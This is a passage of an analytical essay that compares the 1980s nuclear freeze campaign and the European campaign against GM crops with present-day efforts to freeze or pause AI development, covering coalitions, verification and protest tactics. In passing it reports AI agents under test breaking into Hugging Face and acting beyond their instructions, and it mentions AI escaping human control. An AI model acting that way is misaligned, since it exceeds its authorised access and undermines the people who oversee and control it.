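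Getting from one claim to the other requires a further assumption, which history can help test. Suppose AI will cause no visible harm before a catastrophe. This hampers a movement only if movements need visible harm to grow. A past campaign against a forecast danger can show whether they do, even if the technology it opposed had nothing in common with AI. Similarly, a short deadline matters to the extent that laws and treaties take longer than the time available, which depends more on governments than on AI.

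AI could also change politics directly, which would make past cases less useful as guides. Da Rui and Fournes warn that governments will find it harder to constrain AI companies as public services come to depend on their systems. A state that could have halted development with little disruption in 2026 might later have to shut down parts of its own administration to do it. Other industries have made themselves hard to do without, but if AI companies do so faster and more completely, methods that once worked on governments would become less effective because governments would have less power to act.

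## The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

The nuclear freeze was an American campaign for the United States and the Soviet Union to halt the Cold War arms race together. It began in 1980 as one researcher's proposal, and by the summer of 1982 its supporters could fill Central Park. The weapons it opposed could have destroyed most of both countries within hours, and each government feared what the other would do if it stopped building them first. AI campaigners face versions of both problems. If the freeze campaign overcame them, that counts against two of the claimed differences between AI safety and other causes: that the first great failure may be irreversible, and that a side that holds back alone loses ground to its rival.

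### From a four-page call to Central Park

Randall Forsberg was still a doctoral student at MIT when she published her call, a four-page document that Lovely finds dry. It proposed a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. Each country would keep the arsenal it already had.

Months later Ronald Reagan, a long-standing critic of arms control, won the presidency. Members of his administration talked about nuclear war as survivable. One defence official said the United States could fully recover in two to four years, and that everybody would make it if there were enough shovels. According to Lovely, such talk helped the campaign recruit.

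The first votes took place in 1980, before Reagan took office. Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other peace activists put a freeze proposition on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Reagan carried. Lovely takes this as a sign of bipartisan appeal, but the 59% could have included few Reagan voters, since he won Massachusetts that year with about 42% in a three-way race.

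More than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze in March 1982, and that autumn ten states and many cities and counties held referendums on it. Arizona was the only state to reject it. Together the referendums covered about a third of the American electorate, more than any earlier vote on a single issue. None was binding on the officials who controlled nuclear weapons. California's measure, for instance, required the governor to write to the federal government in favour of a freeze.

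On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations special session on disarmament, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in the largest American protest up to that time.

The marchers came from a wide coalition. Henry Maar concludes in *Freeze!*, a history Lovely draws on, that religious groups were the campaign's most significant backers, and he calls the National Conference of Catholic Bishops its "moral backbone". In 1983 the bishops issued a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, which supported agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. Labour unions joined, as did retired admirals, film stars and people who mainly wanted a balanced budget. Parishes and union branches already had members, meeting rooms and newsletters that organisers would otherwise have had to create. Having bishops and admirals among its supporters also made the campaign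 harder to smear when Reagan suggested in late 1982 that some of the people behind it wanted to weaken America.

### Why people supported a two-sided halt

Earlier campaigners had usually fought one weapon at a time. Forsberg thought that most of the public stayed away from such campaigns because they involved technical and quantitative arguments and asked the United States to act alone. Stopping one weapon also didn't prevent the government from funding another or reviving the first. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 but put money into cruise missiles instead, and Reagan revived the bomber in 1981.

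Because the campaign called for a complete halt to the nuclear build-up, supporters didn't need a view on the accuracy of a particular missile. They only had to believe that both countries already had enough weapons. The halt would also apply to both sides, so nobody had to trust the Soviet Union to follow an American example. In 1982 polls, roughly seven in ten Americans favoured a freeze, but support fell steeply when the question supposed that the Soviet Union would end up stronger. The tactic therefore would not have worked without the promise that both sides would stop.

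Defenders of nuclear deterrence thought a freeze was popular because it left out everything difficult. Charles Krauthammer, then a writer for The New Republic, made this criticism with his phrase "strategic vacuity". They argued that deterrence depends on whether enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. To ensure this, a government may need to build new weapons, such as submarines that an enemy can't find, to replace vulnerable land missiles. A freeze would forbid these stabilising weapons along with the dangerous ones. It would also preserve any advantage one side had when it began, and Reagan's officials said the Soviet Union had several.

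Freeze supporters answered that small advantages meant nothing because each side could already destroy the other many times over. They worried more about the accurate new missiles both countries were developing, because a government that can destroy its enemy's weapons on the ground has a reason to shoot first. This was a serious reply, and it makes Krauthammer's phrase look unfair. But it was the kind of technical argument that the simple ask had let supporters avoid, and they needed it as soon as the proposal reached Congress.

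### Congress, the 1984 election and the missile treaty

In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. After that autumn's referendums and midterm elections, the new House passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149, having amended it so that the freeze would lapse if weapons reductions did not follow. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile of the sort a freeze would have stopped. The Senate set the freeze aside that October by 58 to 40.

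The political scientist David Meyer, in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), describes how mainstream politicians took up the freeze and weakened its demand. A member of Congress could vote for both the freeze and the MX missile, then tell supporters of each that he had listened. Leicht fears a similar capture of AI safety, and it happened to the freeze even though its demand was unusually clear.

Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported the freeze, and Reagan beat him in 49 states. The result shows that a position with majority support in polls may decide very few votes. It doesn't show that voters had turned against the freeze, because they had many reasons for their choice, including a recovering economy.

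Three years later, in December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It required both countries to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700. The treaty went further than Forsberg's call in one way, because it removed weapons instead of halting their growth. But it covered only a small part of the two arsenals, and both countries continued to test and produce other weapons.

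### What changed Reagan's course

Lawrence Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) gives the protesters much of the credit for Reagan's move toward arms control. Reagan entered office with little interest in negotiating. By April 1982, as the freeze campaign spread, he was telling people who protested against nuclear war that he was with them, and in June his government opened talks on long-range weapons. Robert McFarlane, who became his national security adviser, later recalled that the White House saw the campaign as a threat to funding for new weapons and to the president's re-election. This is good evidence that the campaign affected what officials said and when they agreed to talk, but weaker evidence that it affected what they were willing to sign, because a government can also open talks to quieten its critics.

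Beth Fischer dates the change to January 1984, when Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) she attributes it largely to his growing fear of nuclear war. A NATO exercise the previous November had alarmed some Soviet officials, who apparently thought it might be cover for an attack, and around the same time Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about the destruction of a Kansas town. If Fischer's date is right, Gorbachev can't have caused the change, because he took power only in March 1985. But the speech also came ten months before an election, which fits the view that Reagan was responding to voters.

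Others argue that the decisive change happened in Moscow. Talks on intermediate-range missiles had collapsed in late 1983. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of military spending on a failing economy, and he made concessions that his predecessors had refused. He accepted larger cuts than the Americans had to make, stopped insisting that the deal also restrict Reagan's missile-defence programme, and agreed to let inspectors in. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives activists some credit for this change too. Western scientists and physicians who opposed the arms race supplied their contacts among Soviet reformers with arguments for restraint. This was mostly an inside strategy, aimed at officials who did not answer to American voters.

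The remaining explanation is military pressure. Peter Schweizer, in *Victory* (1994), argues that Reagan's build-up strained the Soviet system until it collapsed. People who hold this view often cite the missile treaty. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side should have such missiles, and Moscow refused. NATO began to deploy its own in 1983 despite enormous protests in Europe, and in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted terms very close to Reagan's original offer. A freeze in 1982 would have left Moscow with hundreds of missiles that it later destroyed under the treaty, and NATO would have had nothing to trade for them.

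That is a strong argument against the campaign's demand, though it doesn't settle what caused the treaty. The NATO missiles produced no agreement under Gorbachev's predecessors. Reagan's 1981 offer also came a few weeks after very large protests in allied countries, so the protests may have contributed to the offer that military pressure supposedly made Moscow accept. The campaign probably led the American government to negotiate sooner and talk less belligerently than it would have otherwise, but it probably could not have produced the treaty without a change of Soviet leader. It therefore plausibly affected the talks, but its effect on the missiles is very uncertain.

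The freeze campaign offers mixed support for the claim about irreversibility. Millions of people acted to prevent a disaster that might have left no second chance, and governments then limited the danger, whether or not the campaign was the reason. But Americans in 1982 had seen photographs of Hiroshima and films of hydrogen bomb tests, and many had practised hiding under school desks, so they only had to imagine a larger version of something that had already happened. The breach of Hugging Face gives AI campaigners a real example of systems acting beyond their instructions, but getting from that breach to human extinction takes much more imagination.

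### Who wants to freeze AI

Lovely concedes that AI is in many ways unprecedented. ChatGPT spread faster than any earlier consumer software, and AI companies' spending far exceeds that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. He calls the companies' race to replace people with machines the "Obsoleting Project", which matches the title of his book, *Obsolete*. But he doesn't think that stopping it requires a new kind of politics. The freeze campaign made a debate among technical experts accessible to everyone, and it deliberately sought supporters beyond the left-wing groups that began it. This is a good argument that a simple demand can win support for limits on a complicated technology, but a much weaker argument that the support will produce those limits.

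Semafor reported on 30 November 2026 that an anti-AI group was starting a new campaign. The group is probably Irreplaceable, which launched a campaign at about the same time. Rothman cited the report in National Review the next day. Rothman called people who want to freeze AI the technology's most dogmatic opponents and used Krauthammer's verdict to argue against their choice of model.

That verdict is reasonable if success means getting what Forsberg asked for, since no freeze ever took effect. The strategic objection behind it applies less well to AI. Critics in 1982 feared that a halt would lock in Soviet advantages. If American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, as most observers believe, an AI freeze by both countries would lock in an American advantage, and Beijing would have more reason than Washington to refuse it.

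Irreplaceable has kept Forsberg's simplicity but dropped her condition that a rival country freeze too. Its slogan, "Freeze AI Now", mentions no other country, and its plan leads to American federal law. Common Dreams' *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, which carries the plaintiffs' announcement, reports that Irreplaceable's education fund and three other groups have asked a California court to freeze the development of increasingly advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. The plaintiffs rely on existing law and emphasize the companies' own warnings about their products. Even a complete victory would leave Chinese developers free to continue. That is a risk for the campaign, because Americans in the 1980s became less supportive of the nuclear freeze whenever they imagined the other side gaining from it.

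Other campaigners have kept the two-sided demand. Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* reports that about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to ask the American and Chinese leaders to negotiate a ban on superintelligence at a summit in Shenzhen. The group that organised the protest, also called Stop the AI Race, was a partner in Irreplaceable's October walkout, so one coalition includes both one-sided and two-sided demands.

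They now disagree openly. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to what he calls SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that companies, employees and countries should stop regardless of what their rivals do. According to thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander expects the global pause to fail and thinks it will then matter that cautious people are still working at the leading companies. thezvi replies that someone who may be helping to kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue, and that the practical differences between the two views are smaller than they look. The nuclear freeze is relevant to which demand the public will support, but it doesn't help decide whether a worried engineer should resign.

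The AI coalition is also narrower than the one Forsberg's idea attracted. The 18 partners Irreplaceable listed for its walkout include the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE, but no church. Irreplaceable plans to turn to faith leaders in 2027. The coalition behind its lawsuit extends a little further to the right, since one plaintiff is the Alliance for Secure AI, run by the former Tea Party organiser Brendan Steinhauser.

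Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* doubts that people who dislike AI can form an effective coalition. In an NBC survey, 46% of Americans viewed AI negatively and 26% positively, but the critics disagree about what is wrong with it. Some regard talk of extinction as industry hype. Many local opponents of data centres care mostly about water, a problem some AI safety advocates consider greatly exaggerated. These opponents may also lose interest once they have kept a data centre out of their neighbourhood. Supporters of the nuclear freeze had different motives too, but they all feared nuclear war.

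Some AI campaigners hope to copy the way the freeze spread from towns to Congress. In November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, passed a ban on superintelligence. Dave Rollo, who wrote it, accepts that nobody can enforce it yet. In Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), he imagines hundreds of cities passing the same law until state and federal politicians have to take the subject seriously. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, called the ordinance pointless and compared it to banning drugs that are "too strong" without defining strength.

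The mayor, Kerry Thomson, then announced a veto. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) reports that she doubted the city's authority and disliked the idea of monitoring people's private digital activity. The nuclear freeze referendums avoided these problems because they only expressed voters' wishes to the national government. Bloomington's council had similarly passed a resolution in the summer against research on such systems. Campaigners who want to reach Rollo's hundreds of cities would probably get further with resolutions, or with ballot questions, which would also show that ordinary voters agree.

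### Verifying a weapons freeze and an AI freeze

In the early 1980s satellites could photograph missile silos, bomber bases and submarine yards. Seismometers could detect underground nuclear tests, although experts argued about the smallest ones. Production was harder to check, because satellites couldn't photograph what workers were assembling inside a factory. A complete ban on tests is easier to check than a size limit in one respect, because any test is a violation and nobody has to measure whether it exceeded the permitted size.

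Much of the difficulty in verifying arms control was political, though it had looked technical. For decades the largest obstacle was that Moscow would not admit inspectors. In 1986 scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismic stations near the main Soviet test site by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The 1987 treaty then allowed each country's inspectors to visit the other's missile bases, watch missiles being destroyed and permanently monitor the gates of a factory.

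Advocates of an AI freeze first have to define what should stop. Unlike a missile, which harms nobody until someone launches it, an AI model can do harm before it is released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a ban on releasing new models would not have covered them. Most proposals therefore aim to stop training, the computation that produces a new model.

AI training is hard to detect, and Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* attributes much of the scepticism about AI treaties to this, since a developer needs only data centres with suitable equipment. From above, a data centre training a model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The equipment is easier to control because the most advanced chips come from a supply chain in which several companies have near-monopolies, and training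 a leading model takes a huge number of these chips.

A proposal from more than two dozen researchers relies on this, as two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but restrict operations that training requires. They could also set up the chips to run only approved models. Inspectors would then have less need to know what a data centre was doing at a given moment, because its new chips could not train models efficiently.

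This would resemble the monitoring of the missile factory, and it may be the easiest form of AI freeze to verify. But companies already own many chips that can train models, and somebody would have to find and account for those. Better training methods could also let a cheater do more with a small hidden stock over time. Inspectors could watch a missile being cut up, but a finished model is a file, and they could never be sure that they had seen the last copy.

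Checking whether companies follow rules about how they use their software would require people inside the companies. In the column that Denar summarises, Dario Amodei wants Congress to bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train later ones, and he wants independent evaluators to work within the companies. Monitoring by satellite or at chip factories could not confirm that a company was obeying the ban, but an evaluator with access to the company's records might be able to.

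The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years, with measures to stop either from cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls those measures "pretty far-out" and says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale. In 1982, a forecast that American inspectors would soon be stationed outside a Soviet missile factory would have sounded similarly far-fetched. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the inspectors got in after a change of Soviet leadership that American campaigners could not have arranged.

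### Who would have to stop, and what it would cost them

Two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons in the 1980s, so a demand addressed to both covered most of the danger. AI has more developers, including companies that the California lawsuit doesn't name, but the number of governments that matter is still small because the leading developers are mostly in the United States and China. To prepare for a larger group of governments, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. That treaty's record supports both optimists and pessimists. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, but President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them within little more than a decade.

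Private ownership makes a freeze easier in one way, because a court or legislature can give orders to a company, whereas no judge could have ordered the American and Soviet armed forces to stop building missiles. But it also creates opponents of a freeze, because shareholders have some financial interest in the next model. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in what Denar describes as the largest offering in history.

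Companies made money building nuclear weapons, but only governments bought them. A freeze would have saved public money, which is why advocates of a balanced budget could join the campaign. An AI freeze has no such appeal. The commercial loss might be smaller than it sounds, because existing models would stay in use. Semafor's columnist thinks present capabilities are enough for years of innovation and growth, and inference-only chips would serve that use. But investors have paid for much more than today's products. Watson (2026) writes in *The Perils of Pausing AI* that the technology's biggest supporters and critics seem to agree that companies should stop advancing until they understand where AI is going. If so, that agreement will be hardest to keep when companies have to explain the delay to their shareholders.

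The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits together in 1987, which counts against any general claim that competition rules out restraint. The Soviet Union also acted alone, pausing its nuclear tests for 18 months from August 1985 while the Americans continued, and it remained a nuclear superpower. It could pause safely because each country had more than 20,000 warheads, and falling slightly behind would not have left either one defenceless. AI developers have no comparable surplus. Some of them think a small lead could grow rapidly once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, so they see more danger in a short delay. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day it announced its own delay of at least six weeks, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, and one day's trading is weak evidence of whether the company will keep its position. Amodei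 called six weeks very significant in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

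## The European campaign against genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, for example by adding a bacterial gene that makes maize poisonous to insects. American farmers adopted them from 1996 at a speed with few precedents in agriculture, and seed companies expected Europe to follow. Instead, the European Union stopped approving new GM crops in the late 1990s. European farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

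Europeans turned against genetically modified crops, a profitable technology, although nobody had shown that eating them made people ill. The harms they feared were largely forecast, whereas supporters of the nuclear freeze could point to Hiroshima. The campaign is therefore a good test of the claim that AI safety can't win popular support because most of the harm from AI is not yet visible.

### How opposition spread

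Groups such as Britain's Green Alliance began questioning genetic modification in the 1980s, when most people had never heard of it. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) describes this early activism as often academic. Critics met at international conferences, shared papers and worked out objections ranging from ecological damage to patents on living things.

The campaigners had little public following, but in 1990 the EU adopted a law that later proved very useful to them. Companies needed approval before planting or selling a GM crop, and any member country could object. A country could also provisionally ban an approved product if it had reason to think the product was risky. Lynch and Vogel (2001) explain in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* that the law singled out these crops because of how scientists made them, while American regulators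 looked at the finished product.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people who ate beef, after insisting for years that beef was safe. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the episode led shoppers to distrust official assurances about food. That autumn's American soybean harvest was the first to contain GM beans. They made up about 2% of the crop, and exporters didn't separate them from the rest. Soya goes into more than half of all processed foods. Sociology Lens' *If You Plant It, They Will Come* links the growth of public attention in 1997 and 1998 to the discovery that supermarkets were selling unlabelled food containing GM soya. News of Dolly the cloned sheep, which was also unrelated to GM soya, came between these events.

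In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats had stunted growth and weakened immunity after eating GM potatoes. No shop had ever sold the potatoes. The institute suspended him, and in 1999 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, judged his experiment too flawed to support the conclusion. But many people saw the suspension as a cover-up, and newspapers took up his case just as supermarkets were deciding what to do about GM food.

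Mohorčich reproduces surveys in which opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece between 1996 and 1999. Opposition barely changed in the Netherlands, where it stayed low, or in Austria, where 69% were already opposed in 1996. He also cites research by George Gaskell suggesting that the amount of press coverage turned people against the crops, whatever its tone. Charlie Harrison (2023), whose *Go Mobilize?* studies the campaign for lessons about pausing AI, thinks the hostile tone mattered more.

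So the public did mobilise against a forecast harm, which counts against the claimed difference. However, people had just seen a real food disaster, and the forecast was about food they might eat that evening. AI campaigners can hope for a similar transfer of distrust, perhaps from social media, but they would still have to explain a danger that is much harder to picture than unsafe food.

### Why supermarkets gave way

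In March 1998 the British frozen-food chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, promised to keep GM ingredients out of its own-brand products. Friends of the Earth was pressuring other chains with leaflets and news stories, and within about a year nearly every large supermarket and food manufacturer in western Europe had made a similar promise.

Supermarkets could remove GM soya cheaply. Ordinary soya was available and tasted the same, and shoppers got no noticeable benefit from the GM version because the savings went mainly to farmers and seed companies. Supermarkets that kept it risked losing customers to competitors.

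Twenty years of mergers had left Europe with a few big supermarket chains that competed hard on the quality of their food. Each was large enough to tell manufacturers what to buy, and the manufacturers passed the demand on to grain traders and farmers. Some farmers outside the EU stopped planting GM crops because they feared European buyers would refuse the harvest. Mohorčich quotes the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro, who call the supermarkets' position "both very powerful and very vulnerable."

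Monsanto, the American company that dominated the seed market, advertised in Britain and France in 1998. The share of British consumers with a negative view rose from 44% to 51% during the campaign. Lynch and Vogel say the advertisements backfired, but the press was hostile in the same months, so the advertisements may have had no effect.

### How approvals stopped

Meanwhile Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg were objecting to companies' applications or asking for more data before deciding. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave officials in these countries scientific papers and introduced them to sceptical scientists. One activist recalled that the applications were so sketchy that they were easy to criticise. From 1997 several countries also banned crops that the EU had already approved. Because those bans began before Iceland's announcement, Harrison thinks the supermarkets reinforced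 a turn against GM crops that was already under way.

Green parties entered the French government in 1997 and the German one in 1998. France had been one of the strongest supporters of genetically modified crops, but in June 1999 it joined Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg in declaring that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The five then held 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to deny the others the majority they needed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could still have approved crops when governments deadlocked, as it had done with a Swiss company's maize in 1996, but it chose not to.

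The result was a de facto moratorium, which Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe as a political decision to withhold approvals until the EU had a more rigorous system. In the AI debate, this would be called a conditional pause.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the World Trade Organization in May 2003. The EU denied having a moratorium, but the WTO (2006) panel found that one had been in place from June 1999 to August 2003. According to the United Nations legal database InforMEA, the panel also found that none of the national bans in the dispute was based on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not examine whether the products were safe, according to a press report on GMWatch, a site run by opponents of the crops.

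By the time of the ruling, the EU had met its own condition. Laws passed in 2003 required labels on food made from GM ingredients and records that traced those ingredients through the supply chain. Approvals resumed in 2004, but cultivation changed little. Many governments kept voting against new crops, and in 2015 the EU allowed member countries to ban cultivation without claiming any risk to health, which more than half did.

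In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 431 to 201 to loosen the rules for some plants made with newer gene-editing methods, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The looser rules cover only plants with limited changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that more heavily altered plants will stay under the old rules, and that the new rules will not apply until two years after the law enters into force. A temporary halt thus shaped European policy for more than a quarter of a century, which counts against promises that a pause on AI would be short.

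### Why the same crops spread in the United States

In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro (2009) compare the American and British campaigns against GM food. They consider the two movements similar, but find that the British one effectively closed its country's market to GM food while the American one had a negligible impact. They attribute the difference to the structure and culture of the two food industries. American retailers had less power over food processors, so campaigners could influence processors less by putting pressure on retailers.

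Public opinion also differed before any of the scares. In a 1995 survey, 21% of Americans called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 39% of Britons and 57% of Germans. By late 1999 about 60% of the food in American grocery stores came from GM seeds, but only a third of Americans knew that shops sold GM food. American campaigners did succeed against GM potatoes. Restaurant chains worried about protests over their French fries and told farmers so, and the GM potato disappeared. This supports Schurman and Munro's explanation, because the method worked in America when a few large buyers feared for a recognisable product.

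Regulation also gave the European campaigners an advantage that AI campaigners lack. Nobody could sell a new GM crop in the EU without approval, so opponents won whenever officials failed to decide. A developer needs no such permission to train a leading AI model in America or Europe, so delay helps the developer. A licensing law would change this. Harrison mentions a bipartisan 2023 Senate proposal to license the most capable models. Licensing makes a dull slogan, but it would give campaigners many later opportunities to object.

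AI in 2026 also looks more like American soya in 1999 than European soya in 1996, because many people were using it before much opposition had formed. Harrison answers that halting the training of new models would let people keep the ones they already have. Europe's moratorium similarly applied to new approvals, although some countries went further. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets*, an academic study of the European campaign, attributed the campaign's success to "peculiar circumstances" and predicted that changes in world food markets would make that success harder to repeat.

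### Harrison's advice to AI protesters

Harrison surveyed six historians and spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops, but only about ten hours on research into social movements. He is therefore less sure of his conclusions about AI, and his facts about it date from 2023. He discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. His other study, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), covers more protest movements in much less depth.

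He is encouraged by how small the GM protests were. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit, but he found no case in the late 1990s of tens of thousands of people marching against GM crops. A turnout of a few hundred at an AI march is therefore not proof of failure, though the GM protesters also had the support of millions of shoppers who never attended a protest.

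Harrison distinguishes a trigger event from a "warning shot", an incident that causes serious harm or shows that a technology could cause it. Mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep were trigger events, but neither was evidence about whether GM soya was safe. He infers that an AI movement need not wait for a disaster, and that mass redundancies or a strike by AI safety researchers might be enough, provided that organisations are ready to recruit the people who respond. The AI incidents of 2026 are much more closely connected to the feared harm than Dolly was to soya.

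Harrison's main advice on messages is to talk about injustice. A slogan such as "10% chance of extinction is too high" requires people to weigh a probability, and blaming an "arms race" gives them nobody to be angry with. Campaigners against GM crops had a culprit in Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan". Harrison suggests condemning executives who admit that AI might kill everyone and build it anyway, or objecting that so few people are making the decision for the rest. This seems a sound way to recruit, but he supports it more with theories of how movements recruit than with the history of GM crops.

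He also recommends an alliance with artists, whose copyright lawsuits could make models harder to train, though such an alliance would be open to the kind of capture Leicht fears.

Harrison is cautious about tactics. GM activists destroyed trial crops, often secretly, to make research more expensive, and one British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although the moratorium had also made trials less worthwhile. He advises against sabotaging the supply of AI chips, because governments would respond harshly and the public would probably support them. He is more open to disrupting AI conferences or blocking the entrance to a laboratory. Experts he cites favour strategic, non-violent disruption, but studies of its effect on public support conflict. Disruption could also alienate sympathetic researchers inside AI companies,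 a risk GM protesters did not face because they had no allies inside Monsanto.

Harrison concludes that protest is unlikely to bring about an American pause soon, mainly because no party in power wants one. That was still true in late 2026, although Senator Sanders and a few others supported the campaigners.

### Learning from a campaign that may have been wrong

Many scientists regard the campaign as a disaster. In 2000 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the GM foods then on sale to be safe, but recommended long-term studies and stronger oversight of some crops. A larger review by the national academies in 2016 found no good evidence that GM foods were riskier to eat than other foods. Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had helped destroy trial crops, changed his mind and wrote *Seeds of Science*, subtitled *Why we got it so wrong on GMOs*. Harrison agreed that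 Europe had over-regulated the crops after a reader complained that he had left this out.

The campaign may also have harmed people outside Europe. According to a paper from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the American government complained that the moratorium had led some developing countries to restrict trade and research in GM crops. The United States was a party to the dispute, but its complaint was plausible, since Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage in 2002, partly for fear of losing exports to Europe. On this view, the case shows that a movement can win against the evidence, and AI campaigners who copy it are learning how to campaign effectively for a mistaken position.

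The scientists' verdict, however, addresses only some of the campaign's objections. Studies of food safety can't settle whether a few companies should own the patents on seed, or whether shoppers are entitled to a label. Weeds that survive the herbicides used with GM crops have become a real problem for farmers. But much of the campaign's public support came from fears about health, and the campaigners were probably mistaken about those.

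A common reply is that tactics can be judged apart from aims. A leaflet or a boycott works the same way whoever organises it, and someone who studied only movements they agreed with would miss much of what is known about how campaigns win. The pressure on supermarkets fits this view. It depended on worried customers and a cheap substitute for GM soya, and it would have worked at least as well if the soya had been poisonous.

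It holds less well for the requests for more data. Nobody can prove that a product will never do harm, so a determined official can always ask for another study, whether or not the product is safe. Campaigners with a good case can use this method too, but its success isn't evidence that their case is good.

Other methods worked because the audience didn't examine them. These included invoking mad cow disease, which was not evidence about soya, and using the word "Frankenfood" in place of an argument. Such methods would damage AI safety more than they damaged Greenpeace, because AI safety depends on expert warnings, and the researchers who give it credibility would notice the bad arguments and leave.

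The campaign's simplest message was that all genetically engineered crops were suspect, whether a slow-ripening tomato or an insect-resistant cotton plant. This gave the public one thing to oppose, but it also gave regulators a legal category far too broad for the risks. An AI campaign that treats all AI as one menace could expect equally blunt rules, which might burden harmless uses and still miss a dangerous model inside a company. A movement can therefore borrow tactics from a cause it thinks mistaken, but it has to check its own claims separately and consider what kind of law each tactic tends to produce.

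One of Harrison's readers proposed counting how many protest movements look right in hindsight. Harrison answered that many AI researchers are themselves protesting, so a fairer comparison would be the atomic scientists who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* after the Manhattan Project. The researchers' protests are a reason to take warnings about AI more seriously than warnings about GM food, but they don't make it any safer to copy the GM campaign's weaker arguments.

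### Whether buyers or regions could refuse AI

Harrison doubts that a boycott could stop AI development, because in 2023 developers were deliberately losing money, AI was in too many products to avoid, and many people used it for free. The first reason has weakened now that Anthropic has public shareholders. The bigger obstacle is the lack of a substitute. A supermarket could replace GM soya with conventional soya, but a business that gives up AI has to do the work some other way, while its competitors may keep using AI. Businesses can switch AI developers fairly easily, however, so large customers might be able to insist on particular safety practices, even though they are unlikely to stop buying AI.

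Europe as a whole also lost little by opting out. It was close to self-sufficient in maize, and the main expected benefit of GM seeds for its farmers was lower costs. It still imports GM soya for animal feed, which would have been expensive to give up, and doesn't require a label on the meat. A region that refused advanced AI could lose much more, and its residents might not comply. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that disguises a user's location rose by 400%.

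A successful regional halt would protect people less from AI than it did from GM crops. Europeans feared for their own food and countryside, and keeping the crops out protected both from whatever danger there was, although the area planted worldwide doubled between 1999 and 2004. An AI system that escaped human control in California would threaten Europeans even if Europe had banned it. Developers could also move to avoid restrictions. Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, found that protest led some German drug companies to shift investment away from biotechnology projects at home, and Harrison expects AI companies to leave for Texas if California restricts training.

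A regional rule can change what producers do abroad if they can't ignore the region's market, as happened with farmers outside Europe. To have the same effect on AI, Europe would have to refuse to admit a model unless its developer had followed certain rules while training it, wherever the training took place. If the rules applied only to the version sold in Europe, the developer could offer a more restricted product there and carry on as before at home. The United States has more leverage, because many of the leading developers are American and it has considerable control over the supply of advanced chips. Harrison therefore studied the prospects for an American pause, although his evidence came from Europe.

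## American environmentalism and the party divide over climate

An American law to limit AI would probably need votes from both parties, because 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills. American environmentalism is a test of whether a danger to everyone will win those votes. Politicians of both parties once competed to protect the environment, but by the 2010s few issues divided the parties more.

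### From unanimous votes to party-line votes

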